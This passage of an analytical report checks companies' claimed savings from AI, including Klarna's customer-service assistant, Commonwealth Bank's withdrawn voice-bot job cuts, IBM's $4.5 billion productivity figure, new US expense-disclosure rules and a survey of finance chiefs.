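| March 2025 | Work of over 800 agents, $39 million saved | Probably the same budget | 2024 | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Service cost per transaction down from 32 to 19 cents | First quarter of 2023 | Two years | Only if Klarna records them as service costs |
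| November 2025 | Work of 853 agents, $60 million saved | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave the baseline for the $40 million in an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. The figure was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the outside firms that answer its customers and what it now expected to pay them. The budget presumably predates the assistant, but Klarna would have to show it to someone for the baseline to be checked. The difference also leaves out AI fees, although the press release called it an improvement in profit, which should be calculated after those fees.

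The fees alone probably did not cancel the saving. At the first month's pace, the assistant would hold 27.6 million conversations a year, so the $40 million gain comes to about $1.45 per conversation. The general-purpose sales agent in the 2026 shop test cost 14 cents a conversation, which would be $3.9 million a year at Klarna's volume. Klarna's model in 2024 may well have cost more, but at 50 cents a conversation, fees would still take only about a third of the gain. The pay of the engineers who built the assistant and the cost of rewriting the manuals it relies on are harder to guess.

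### How many agents is 2.3 million chats?

If 700 agents had held the 2.3 million conversations, each would have handled about 3,300 in the month, or roughly 20 an hour. Klarna said that before the assistant, queries took an average of 11 minutes to resolve, so each agent would have had to run between three and four chats at once without a break.

Agents run several chats at once. In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast interview, Siemiatkowski recalled doing so himself when he tried the job. He gave the old average as 14 minutes instead of 11, and said customers waited that long partly because agents were busy with other chats. The fall from 11 minutes to 2 is therefore mostly a gain for customers, and multiplying it by an hourly wage doesn't give the labour saving.

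The number of agents depends heavily on how many chats each of them is assumed to juggle:

| Chats an agent handles at once | Agents needed for 2.3 million chats a month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1,250 |
| 3.6 | 700 |

From the same chat log, Klarna could have claimed a saving of 2,000 agents, since the assistant was handling two-thirds of the chats and Klarna normally used 3,000 agents. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna now needed "a little more than 2,000" agents, which fits a reduction of 700 or somewhat more. A reduction near 700 makes sense if the assistant handles the quick questions and people handle the disputes, along with any phone calls and emails.

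But an outsider cannot reproduce the 700 figure without Klarna's conversion rule. An assistant that answers instantly, at any hour and in more than 35 languages may also hold conversations that no human would have had. Nor does the assistant resolve the chats of customers who type "agent" at once, as Siemiatkowski says many do. However, Klarna also reported 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, which would reduce the work left for people.

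The rise from 700 to 853 agents may reflect growth in Klarna's users rather than a more capable assistant. Klarna's spokesperson still put the assistant's share of queries at two-thirds in May 2025. In the third quarter of that year, Klarna had 32 percent more active users than a year before. If queries grew with users and the assistant kept the same share of them, it would replace more hypothetical agents without improving. The saving from these avoided hires depends on how many queries the extra users would have brought to a human.

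### What the accounts confirm

Klarna's published accounts include a line for customer service and operations. According to Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter that went through the prospectus, this spending fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. It fell more in 2023, before the assistant existed ($47 million), than in 2024, the assistant's first year ($37 million).

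The accounts cannot show what 2024 would have cost without the assistant. Three simple assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption about 2024 without the assistant | Service cost | Saving against the actual $203 million |
|---|---|---|
| Costs keep falling by 16 percent, as in 2023 | $201 million | −$2 million |
| Costs stay at the 2023 level | $240 million | $37 million |
| Costs grow 14 percent, like the value of purchases through Klarna | $274 million | $71 million |

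Klarna's estimate that it saved $39 million implies that it would have spent $242 million without the assistant, almost exactly what it spent the year before. Whatever budget Klarna used, its estimate is close to a before-and-after comparison. It may be too low, because the company was growing, or too high, because Klarna had just cut the same costs by a sixth without the assistant.

AI may have caused part of the fall in 2023, though. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia that one team used OpenAI's technology to build a "co-pilot" that helped staff settle disputes between shoppers and merchants, and that it soon cleared a backlog that had always been there. If that tool was running for much of 2023, AI had already lowered the baseline. He also said that Klarna's manuals for human agents had been substandard, and that the AI project led the company to improve them. Better manuals would have helped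 human agents resolve queries faster even without a bot, so they account for some of the gain in 2024. Klarna also sold its checkout business that year, which may have reduced the number of queries.

The $39 million saving was small for Klarna, at 1.3 percent of its $2.9 billion in total expenses in 2024, according to The Information. The prospectus also listed other AI savings, including $4.8 million from automating an engineering task. But Klarna's net profit that year, just before the share sale, was only $21 million. If the $39 million is taken at face value, Klarna would have made a loss without the assistant, although a $171 million gain from selling the checkout business contributed far more to the profit.

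Klarna can calculate its claimed 40 percent fall in cost per transaction from its own ledger, so the figure sounds more precise than the agent counts, but the comparison starts in the first quarter of 2023, a year before the assistant. In the first quarter of 2025 Klarna spent $51 million on service and operations, or about 268 million transactions at 19 cents each. At the old 32 cents, they would have cost $86 million. The difference is $35 million a quarter, or about $140 million a year. That is more than twice the largest saving Klarna has attributed to the assistant, so even on Klarna's own figures, most of the 40 percent has some other cause.

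A change in the kinds of purchases people make could explain a fall in Klarna's customer service cost per transaction. Suppose an online order costs Klarna an average of 25 cents in customer service, because some parcels go missing, and a card payment in a shop costs 5 cents. If card payments grow from a tenth of all transactions to four-tenths, the average falls from 23 cents to 17 without any change in how Klarna answers queries. The 25-cent and 5-cent costs are hypothetical, but Klarna's customers have shifted towards card payments. Its card had 6.5 million active users in mid-2026, up from 1.3 million a year earlier.

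### Sixty million dollars over what period?

In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant had saved $60 million and could do the work of 853 agents, which is about $70,300 per agent. If the $60 million is an annual saving, that is what Klarna would otherwise pay a supplier each year for each agent, and it would also cover the supplier's managers, offices and profit.

Saving $70,300 per agent is a lot for outsourced work. The same division gives $57,100 for the February 2024 forecast and at most $48,750 for the 2024 result in the prospectus, so the cost of an agent would have risen by at least 44 percent in a year. In 2023, Klarna's entire service and operations bill came to $80,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 agents it used, and some of that money must have gone on other things. The $70,300 is possible if the replaced agents mostly worked in expensive countries, but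 it is near the top of the plausible range.

The $60 million could instead be the total saved since the launch. Subtracting the $39 million for 2024 leaves $21 million for the first three quarters of 2025, or $28 million a year. The saving would then be only $32,800 a year for each of the 853 agents, and the total annual saving would have fallen while the number of replaced agents grew.

Klarna's accounts allow a rough check of the two readings. Service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. On the annual reading, the assistant saved about $10 million in the earlier quarter and $15 million in the later one, so costs without it would have risen from $52 million to $65 million. That is a 25 percent increase, close to the 26 percent rise in revenue over the same period. On the cumulative reading, the later saving is $7 million, and costs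 without the assistant would have risen by only 10 percent. The annual reading therefore seems more likely, though the check assumes that the $39 million figure was right. A 20 percent levy on the assistant's savings would come to $12 million a year on the annual reading and $5.6 million on the cumulative one.

Klarna's later results do not settle the question. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported service and operations costs of $58 million, up from $51 million, while revenue grew 27 percent. The release does not give the number of agents or any saving from AI. Its figure of 3.8 million transactions a day would put the service cost at about 17 cents per transaction, so unit cost has probably kept falling while the total has risen. In the third quarter, revenue grew 12 percent, according to Retail-News' *Klarna wächst im dritten Quartal und verringert Nettoverlust* (2026).

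Klarna is serving more purchases, so nobody can find the $60 million by looking for a fall in spending. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers the subsidiary that owns its bank, puts operating expenses before credit losses 4 percent higher than in 2024. The directors attribute the increase mainly to share-based pay and exchange rates, and do not mention savings from AI in that discussion.

### The employees who left were other people

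Klarna's own workforce also shrank. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus figures in Banking Dive (2025). By late 2025 it had about 2,900. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna doesn't employ customer service agents. They work for contractors, so replacing the 853 agents lowers Klarna's bills from those contractors but doesn't reduce its own headcount.

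He also told Sequoia that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job, because the contractors had plenty of other clients. Klarna saves cash whether or not the agents lost their jobs. But a government trying to tax the replacement of workers would have difficulty, since the agents may be answering another company's calls from the same desk, possibly in another country.

Siemiatkowski said the workforce shrank because Klarna stopped hiring in October 2023 and let people leave. Fortune (2024) reported that the total wage bill was shrinking and that he had promised the remaining employees faster pay rises from the gains. Those pay rises would reduce the saving. Headcount fell by 21 percent between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, but if average pay rose by 10 percent, payroll fell by less than 14 percent.

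A hiring freeze can produce this kind of decline with or without AI. If a fifth of employees leave each year and nobody replaces them, 5,527 people become about 2,830 after three years, close to the actual number. AI contributed to the decline only if Klarna would otherwise have filled the vacancies, and Klarna had other reasons to shrink. It cut about 800 jobs in 2022, which Siemiatkowski attributed to a change in investors' mood and said had nothing to do with AI. If Klarna had kept shrinking by 10 percent a year without AI, it would have had about 4,480 employees at the end of 2024, and AI would explain only half of the fall since 2022.

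In the prospectus, Klarna gave its reason as a "strategic decision" to reduce headcount and become more efficient by using AI and "focusing on what really matters". Dropping projects that don't matter can also eliminate jobs, and Klarna didn't specify in that sentence how many it cut for that reason. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* links Klarna's adoption of AI to a 50 percent fall in headcount since the beginning of 2022, but that period includes the 800 jobs cut in 2022, before ChatGPT had become a business tool.

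Klarna (2026) reported revenue per employee of nearly $1.4 million in its results for the first quarter of 2026, four times the 2022 level. Revenue had roughly doubled while the workforce had roughly halved. Part of that revenue is interest on loans, which can grow quickly without extra staff but brings funding costs and bad debts. A company can also improve the ratio by outsourcing a department, because contractors do not count as employees.

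### Klarna hires people again

In May 2025, Klarna began recruiting human customer service workers again. Its spokesperson told CX Dive that it wanted people for "empathy, expertise, and real conversations", and Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to speak to a human. He described the new workforce as an "Uber type" arrangement. Klarna said customer satisfaction had not dropped after the AI assistant's rollout and that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and it did not present the hiring as a retreat.

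Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs. She said that customers complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off service representatives who knew the company well. The claim about layoffs seems to conflict with Siemiatkowski's statement that the agents were never employees, unless she meant contractors. She also wondered how much of the claimed saving was meant to improve Klarna's image before the share sale.

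Klarna's satisfaction figures don show which of these accounts is right. Klarna reports that customers rate the assistant about as highly as human agents, but the assistant gets easier questions. Suppose human agents handle equal numbers of password resets and disputed payments, and score 4.5 out of 5 on resets and 3.5 on disputes, for an average of 4.0. An assistant that handles only resets and scores 4.0 would be "on par" with them overall, even though they score higher on resets. Random assignment, as in the experiments with support agents, would remove this problem.

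The new hires may also mean that 853 overstates the net number of agents replaced. If the assistant displaced 853 agents and Klarna then hired, for example, 100 people because some customers had been badly served, the net replacement would be 753. The number of people hired is not public, so nobody outside Klarna can make this correction. The new hires' pay should at least appear in Klarna's customer service costs, and may explain some of the $8 million increase in the third quarter of 2025.

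By then, Klarna's executives sounded less enthusiastic about savings. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that Klarna had saved about $2 million by replacing Salesforce software with tools it built using AI. Siemiatkowski considered that amount insignificant to investors, who wanted growth. The finance chief, Niclas Neglen, said that AI was "definitely not just a cost play".

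### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles because of a new AI voice bot that answered calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Most of what follows is the Finance Sector Union's side, from its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

Members told the union that the bank's claim was "an outright lie". They said calls were rising and the bank was coping by offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. The bank withdrew the cuts in August, before a hearing set for the 25th. It promised to apologise to the 45 employees, who could keep their jobs or still take a payment to leave.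 According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

The bank's own figure was reason enough to doubt the plan. Suppose a full-time employee spends 30 hours a week on calls, not counting leave, breaks, training and waiting for calls.

| Average call | Time for 2,000 calls a week | Staff occupied | Calls a week needed to occupy 45 staff |
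|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 233 hours | 8 | 11,600 |
| 10 minutes | 333 hours | 11 | 8,100 |

The bot would have replaced 8 to 11 people, about a fifth of the 45 the bank planned to cut. If staff spent only 20 hours a week on calls, the range would be 12 to 17. The 2,000 calls would have to last 40 minutes each to occupy 45 people for 30 hours a week. The bot's calls were probably shorter than average, because a bot tends to take the simple ones. At three minutes each, 2,000 calls would occupy just over three people.

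Several explanations could reconcile the numbers. The 45 may have done other work that the bank no longer wanted, or some may have been part-time. If the bank meant that calls were falling by a further 2,000 every week, four to six weeks of that decline would account for all the jobs, but then staff should have noticed the drop in calls. If each job cost A$100,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, the announced cut would save A$4.5 million a year. The 2,000 calls would account for A$0.8 million to A$1.1 million of that, before subtracting the cost of the bot.

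The bot may still have worked. Suppose staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week, demand rises to 55,000 and the bot takes 2,000. The remaining 53,000 calls require 12 to 17 more people than before. Without the bot, the bank would have needed another 8 to 11. The bank could then have been right that the bot took calls, and the employees right that more calls were reaching them. The mistake was to cut staff from last month's level when the bot had only reduced the number of extra people that rising demand required.

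Management's reported admission suggests that the bank knew calls had increased but expected the increase to pass. If so, its error was in forecasting demand, and testing the bot could not have revealed it.

### Why only one claim met a challenge

Klarna has published far more numbers than Commonwealth Bank did. Outsiders can follow its service costs every quarter and work out that they did not fall by $60 million. But they cannot test the claimed saving, because Klarna does not disclose its supplier budget, the number of queries or how it converts chats into an equivalent number of agents.

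The bank's claim was narrower. It concerned 45 identifiable jobs in one part of the business, and it implied that staff should have less to do, which they could check within days. The staff had a union and a strong reason to object. Overtime offers also showed up in payroll records. If the case had continued, both sides could have argued over a call log in front of a tribunal.

It did not go that far, so the evidence on the 2,000 calls has not improved. The reversal shows that the 45 jobs were still needed, but not how many calls the bot handled. An auditor trying to calculate the bot's saving would have to start again from the bank's logs.

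The people best placed to contradict Klarna worked for several contractors in different countries. An agent whose employer moved them to another client had no dismissal to contest with Klarna, and could see only a small part of the change. The hours the contractors billed before and after February 2024 would show whether the work of about 700 people disappeared, although not whether the assistant was the reason. The contractors have little to gain from publishing those figures, since doing so would show their other clients how much of the contractors' work a bot can replace.

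## IBM's $4.5 billion and what company accounts show

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank made claims only about customer service. IBM, the American technology company, has claimed savings of $4.5 billion across its whole business, which is 75 times the largest saving Klarna has attributed to its assistant. IBM's shares trade in the US, so it publishes long, audited accounts every year, and an outsider might hope to find the $4.5 billion in them.

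### A yearly rate or a three-year total

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in January 2026 earnings remarks that the company was "exiting 2025 with $4.5 billion of annual run-rate savings". A run-rate saving is the level reached at one moment, projected over a full year. On that wording, IBM was spending about $375 million a month less by December than it otherwise would have. A month after those remarks, Krishna wrote in his shareholder letter for IBM's *2025 Annual Report* that the company had delivered about $4.5 billion in productivity savings "since the beginning of 2023", which sounds like a total for three years.

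The two statements are far apart. The table assumes that savings started from zero in January 2023 and grew at a constant pace.

| | $4.5 billion is the yearly rate | $4.5 billion is the three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate at the end of 2025 | $4.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Saved during 2025 | $3.75 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Saved from 2023 to 2025 | $6.75 billion | $4.5 billion |

A 20 percent levy on the savings from 2025 would be $750 million on the first reading and $500 million on the second. If the tax authority applied the rate to the published figure, it would charge $900 million.

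Both statements could be true if most of the savings came late in the period, but more likely the letter just leaves out the word "annual". In October 2025, IBM had forecast the figure as an annual run rate, and in January it expected another $1 billion of savings in 2026 to bring that rate to $5.5 billion. In April, the finance chief, James Kavanaugh, spoke of $4.5 billion saved "since 2023" and the same extra $1 billion in 2026, according to IBM (2026). If the $4.5 billion were a total, IBM would be expecting to save less in 2026 than the $1.5 billion a year it had averaged so far, yet Kavanaugh described the programme as accelerating.

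IBM has been imprecise about the figure elsewhere too. In its *The future is now* (2025), Joanne Wright, the executive in charge of the programme, writes that IBM is on track to reach $4.5 billion by the end of 2025, but a few paragraphs later she counts the $4.5 billion among the gains of the past two years.

Even a correctly labelled run rate is partly a forecast. If a project starts saving IBM $1 million a month in December, it adds $12 million to the rate, although IBM has saved only $1 million by the end of that month. The project may stop working in March, or a supplier may raise its price. A company that adds each new project at its full yearly value and never removes the ones that lapse will report a total that never falls. IBM does not explain in these statements how it treats lapsed projects.

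### The parts IBM has named

IBM has published figures for some parts of the total. Most come from Wright's article. The help-desk figure is from IBM's *Productivity with AI and innovation*, a marketing case study from February 2026, and the number of human-resources roles is from SiliconANGLE's *Strong revenue performance sends IBM stock soaring after-hours* (2026).

| Part | Amount | What IBM credits |
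|---|---|---|
| IT costs since 2022 | About $600 million | Better information on IT spending |
| Customer support since 2022 | $165 million | AI for customers and support staff |
| IT help desk | $18 million at first | AI agents and automation |
| Human-resources roles | 200 | AI agents |
| Staff time in 2024 | 3.9 million hours | Automation and AI |

The first two figures add up to $765 million, or 17 percent of $4.5 billion. But if they are totals for about three years, they average $255 million a year, or 6 percent of a yearly rate of $4.5 billion. The $18 million may already be part of the $600 million. Assuming each of the 200 roles cost $100,000 a year, they add another $20 million a year.

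The 3.9 million hours don't account for the remaining $3.7 billion either. At an assumed $50 each, they are worth $195 million, and each would have to be worth about $950 to cover the full amount. Wright also writes that staff use the time for more rewarding work, so much of it is freed capacity. IBM may well have a complete list of projects, but outsiders can see only a small part of it.

AI accounts for an even smaller share. IBM credits the largest item, the $600 million, to Apptio, which tracks a company's IT spending. It let managers see the full cost of their systems and decide where to spend less, which is ordinary cost control. The $165 million and the $18 million are the only sizeable dollar savings that IBM ties to AI, and together make up about 4 percent of the total.

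The human-resources savings are also hard to attribute to AI. IBM's assistant AskHR answers 94 percent of common questions from staff, but the case study traces this result to a project that began in 2016. It attributes a 40 percent cut in the department's budget over four years to "overall transformation efforts". Wright says IBM first drops tasks nobody needs, then simplifies what is left, and only then automates it. If dropping a form saves an hour and a chatbot then handles the remaining half-hour of work, AI accounts for at most half an hour of the savings.

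Kavanaugh said in January that IBM had sped up its productivity initiatives in late 2025 because it was about to buy Confluent, a data company, and wanted to soften the effect on its profit margin. As a result, IBM paid for job cuts that it could have made without any AI.

AI may have contributed more than 4 percent, because IBM has itemised so little. The largest omission may be software development. In January, Krishna said that more than 20,000 employees were using Bob, IBM's AI coding tool, and reported average productivity gains of 45 percent. A developer who is 45 percent more productive can do the same work in 69 percent of the time. If each of the 20,000 costs $150,000 a year, again an assumed figure, the freed time is worth about $930 million a year.

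But that gain is self-reported, and METR's first trial showed that developers' own estimates can be far off. By April, IBM was giving the same 45 percent average for its entire developer workforce, which is a little surprising because the people a tool suits best tend to adopt it first. IBM's research and development spending rose by 11 percent in 2025, so the company appears to have used any gain to build more software instead of cutting spending.

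IBM also sells the tools it credits for the savings. It calls itself "Client Zero", the first customer for its own products, and the case study ends with a list of them, including Apptio. By the end of 2025, IBM had signed more than $12.5 billion of generative AI business, over $10.5 billion of it in consulting. Reporting a large saving therefore helps IBM market its products. The saving is also a poor guide to what a customer would save, because IBM can run its own software without paying what customers pay.

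### What IBM's accounts show

The savings show most clearly in selling, general and administrative expense, which covers most sales, finance and office staff. It rose by 2.2 percent in 2025, from $19.7 billion to $20.1 billion. IBM's management estimates, in rounded figures, that newly acquired businesses added 4 percentage points, other acquisition costs 1 point and exchange rates 1 point, while productivity and related changes subtracted 4 points, or about $0.8 billion.

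That division is management's estimate, and other baselines give other answers:

| Assumption about 2025 without new savings | Expense | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2024 | $19.7 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| IBM's own breakdown | $20.9 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Growth in line with revenue (7.6 percent) | $21.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

These savings come from only one line of the accounts and are on top of those IBM had already made by 2024. If the yearly rate grew steadily to $4.5 billion, IBM saved about $1.5 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. It is plausible that $0.8 billion of that came from administration and the rest from research or the cost of serving clients. If $4.5 billion is instead the total over three years, the increase would be $1.0 billion, which is also plausible. The accounts are therefore consistent with IBM's claim, but also with much smaller savings.

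A company's total spending can fall for reasons unrelated to savings, and it can rise even when the company has saved money. IBM's total expense fell by 2.6 percent in 2025, but only because the previous year included $3.1 billion of one-off pension charges. Excluding those charges and some acquisition costs, expense rose by 9.6 percent, or $2.4 billion. Part of that increase came from exchange rates and smaller gains from selling businesses. Much of the rest was deliberate, since IBM uses its savings to pay for research and acquisitions. If a company saves $1 million on its help desk and spends it on quantum computing, its total spending stays the same even though the help desk costs less.

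Acquisitions also change what the accounts measure. IBM spent $8.3 billion on them in 2025 and $11.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to IBM (2026). Each purchase brings in new staff, customers and offices, so a before-and-after comparison no longer covers the same business. IBM also expects to cut $500 million a year from the combined spending of IBM and Confluent by the end of 2027. Merging companies can save money without AI by combining duplicate departments such as payroll.

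Headcount is a slightly better guide. IBM reported about 288,000 employees at the end of 2022 and 270,000 two years later in its annual filings. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, having 18,000 fewer would lower annual costs by $1.8 billion. The number of jobs cut was probably higher, because acquisitions added people, but some of the work may have moved to contractors or to countries with lower pay.

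Cutting jobs also costs money. IBM recorded "workforce rebalancing" charges of $696 million in 2024 and $670 million in 2025. It recorded about another $0.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBM (2026). A charge that recurs every year is a running cost rather than a transition cost. IBM does not specify whether the $4.5 billion is before or after these charges. It excludes them from adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and several other items. Adjusted EBITDA therefore reflects the payroll savings from job cuts but not the severance pay.

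### Where a saving would sit

If the invented support team belonged to a listed company, the company's accounts would have no line for the recurring saving of $240,000. They would include the costs used to calculate it, but only as parts of larger totals.

Companies usually group costs by purpose. A support agent's pay may be in the cost of sales, a recruiter's in administration and a programmer's in research, so payroll is spread over at least three lines. AI subscriptions are spread out in the same way, because each department's fees are grouped with its other software, consultants and travel. Severance may have its own line or be part of a larger restructuring charge that also covers closed offices. The training and redesign costs behind the productivity J-curve are mostly included in ordinary expenses and not listed separately.

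Profit also depends on how accountants treat software that a company builds for itself. Depending on the type of work and the stage of the project, they either expense the cost immediately or record it as an asset and spread the cost over several years. If a company spends $10 million on a support bot that saves $4 million a year, expensing the whole amount lowers first-year profit by $6 million, while spreading the cost over five years raises it by $2 million, even though the cash spent and the saving are the same.

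IBM reports $313 million of "investment in software" for the first half of 2026 but doesn't separate products for sale from tools for its own staff. It also reports a combined charge of $1.5 billion for the same six months, which covers software already on its books as well as brands, patents and other assets from companies it has bought.

### A new US rule on expenses

Investors have long asked for a clearer breakdown of expenses, and a new accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will provide part of one. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, issued it in November 2024. According to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, public companies will have to show in a table how much of each main expense line went on inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets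 and, for oil and gas producers, depletion. Most of the remainder will be grouped as "other".

The standard applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. A company that uses the calendar year will publish its first table, covering 2027, in early 2028 and will add quarterly tables from 2028. Some companies asked for more time, but FASB's chair, Richard Jones, said in June that the date stands, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026).

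Employee compensation will be the most useful category for anyone looking for AI savings. It covers wages, bonuses, shares, benefits and severance pay, and most companies will have to show one-time severance separately. If IBM's administrative compensation costs fell for three years while its revenue grew, outsiders would at least know that something had changed there.

They would not know what. The category covers only a company's own employees, so the effect of AI on it depends on who did the work before:

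| Change at the invented firm | Employee compensation | "Other" expense |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces 30 employees | Falls by $1.5 million | Rises by the AI fee |
| A contractor replaces 30 employees | Falls by $1.5 million | Rises by the contractor's bill |
| AI replaces a contractor's 30 agents | No change | Falls by the contractor's bill, less the AI fee |
| AI lets the firm grow without hiring | No change | Rises by the AI fee |

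The first two rows look the same, although only one involves AI. The third row describes Klarna's situation, and the table would show no fall in compensation. In the fourth, the accounts would show a new cost and nothing to offset it.

Pay can also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of work. The cost of shares that IBM gave its employees rose by $404 million in 2025, partly because of an acquisition. At $100,000 a job, that increase would offset the savings from cutting about 4,000 jobs. The standard does not require a company to publish the number of employees behind each figure, which would help readers separate job cuts from other changes in pay.

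The standard's late start may matter most. Companies may choose to apply it only to future years, in which case their first table will have no earlier year for comparison. A company that rolled out AI between 2023 and 2026 could then publish detailed figures for the period after the change but none for the period before. It may choose to restate earlier years, and a government planning a levy could require it to.

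### Who checks the claim

The auditor's opinion in IBM's annual report covers the financial statements and their notes, but not Krishna's letter, which comes before them. US auditors must read the rest of an annual report and consider whether anything in it clearly conflicts with the statements, but they don't have to verify it. A savings figure can hardly conflict with accounts that have no line for savings. Auditors don't have to read earnings remarks, articles and case studies at all, because these are separate documents. They will check the tables required by ASU 2024-03, which will be in the notes, although companies may use reasonable estimates to fill them in.

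The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has rules for financial measures that depart from standard accounting. A company that publishes an adjusted profit, for example, must also give the nearest standard figure and show how it got from one to the other. IBM does this for its operating expense. The note under Krishna's letter lists several such measures, including free cash flow and revenue growth without exchange-rate effects, but not productivity savings. It's hard to see how IBM could reconcile those savings with a standard figure, because it would have to start from what it would have spent without them, and no accounting standard defines that.

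SEC staff guidance on restructuring comes closer. It asks companies to tell investors how much they expect a restructuring plan to save and to explain any shortfall later. This at least sets a figure in advance, but the guidance applies to a specific plan to close sites or cut jobs, whereas IBM's programme combines more than 155 AI uses with many other changes.

The law also forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important, in any document. In January 2025 the SEC used it against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders still needed human help. For a time Presto had also failed to disclose that another company owned the technology in its customers' restaurants. Presto settled without admitting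 or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's weak finances.

The SEC could prove its case because Presto had made a claim about what its product did. Records could show whether a person had stepped in on a customer's order, so the SEC didn't need to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The SEC's order did not establish whether restaurants saved money. They may have, since one remote worker can help several restaurants at lower pay. Even a fully automatic system could cost more than the staff it replaced.

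The SEC would find it much harder to prove that a savings figure was false. It would have to show that IBM had no reasonable basis for its baseline, and IBM could defend a wide range of baselines. US law also shields IBM's forecast of $5.5 billion for the end of 2026, because it protects forecasts that come with adequate warnings. In October, Kavanaugh credited IBM's productivity initiatives with "tangible returns", which is too vague to test.

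IBM says in its case study that it measured the business outcomes of every initiative, so it probably has a list of projects with the saving from each. A tax inspector could demand that list and compare the largest entries with the budgets IBM approved before those projects began.

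## What surveys and records of many firms show

Klarna and IBM chose to publish their savings, but companies with no savings to report rarely announce that. Surveys can reach those companies too. Economists have asked thousands of executives what AI has done for their firms, and others have looked for its effects in payrolls, supplier payments and financial accounts.

### Two answers from the same finance chiefs

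Between November 2025 and January 2026, Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies. The median company had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. One question asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. Others asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, which gives a second estimate:

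Implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

Executives reported much larger gains in revenue per worker from AI than their figures for revenue and employment implied. If AI raised a company's revenue by 3 percent and its employment by 1 percent, for example, revenue per worker rose by about 2 percent. The reported and implied gains would probably be similar if each executive had a consistent picture of the company.

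| Productivity gain due to AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, average | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied, average | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Reported, median company | 0% | 3.0% |
| Implied, median company | 0% | 0% |

At a company with 118 employees, a gain of 1.8 percent equals the work of about two people, and a gain of 0.6 percent equals the work of less than one. At least half of the executives reported no gain for 2025, and at least three-quarters gave answers that implied none.

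The implied gain is also an opinion, although the study's abstract calls it "measured". A company's accounts show its total revenue, but the executive has to guess how much of it is due to AI. The lower figure therefore can't verify the higher one as an audit would.

### Where the missing revenue might be

If a company keeps all its workers and each produces 1.8 percent more, its output rises by 1.8 percent. It can sell the extra output, store it, or pass the gain on to customers through better quality or lower prices. Revenue would rise by the same percentage only if the company sold all the extra output at current prices.

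Baslandze and colleagues think much of the revenue is delayed. They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain they expect for 2026, both overall and in each of four broad sectors. That fits a one-year delay. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people, and 85 percent of companies planned to invest in AI that year, up from 59 percent in 2025. If some of that new investment pays off quickly, less of the revenue expected for 2026 is delayed revenue from 2025. A delay is also easier to explain at a factory, which can build up stock, than at a consultancy, which can't store this year's spare hours and sell them next year.

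Better quality could explain the gap even if there was no delay. Executives named quality and faster decisions among the main benefits of AI. Such benefits may reach customers without adding to revenue, as when the insurer settled claims faster for the same premium.

Executives may also be too optimistic. Baslandze and colleagues show that the people in their survey forecast their own companies' sales, prices and wages well. However, executives can check a sales forecast against the year's accounts, and they have no such record for checking an estimate of what AI did. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even on tasks they had just finished themselves, and a finance chief is usually further from the work.

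Rounding could create a gap between the reported and implied productivity gains, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to midpoints, counting "little to no change" as zero. Suppose AI raised a company's revenue by 0.9 percent and cut its employment by 0.9 percent. An honest executive would choose "little to no change" for both, so the implied gain would be zero. Output per worker would have risen by 1.8 percent, which falls in the range of 1 to 5 percent and counts as 3. For such cases to explain the whole average gap of 1.2 points, they would have to make up 40 percent of all companies, and at most half of companies reported any gain for 2025. The researchers also found a similar gap when they used the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints.

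Delay and optimism are harder to tell apart, because both lead to high reported gains and low revenue in the first year. Surveying the same executives again in early 2027 could help, because the extra revenue they expected for 2026 should have arrived by then. But they would still be estimating how much of it was due to AI.

### Most of the gain is not a saving

The same executives reported that AI had almost no effect on employment in 2025, so the implied gain of 0.6 percent consists almost entirely of extra revenue. The formula also doesn't subtract AI fees. A company could therefore have an implied gain while spending more on staff and software than it would have without AI.

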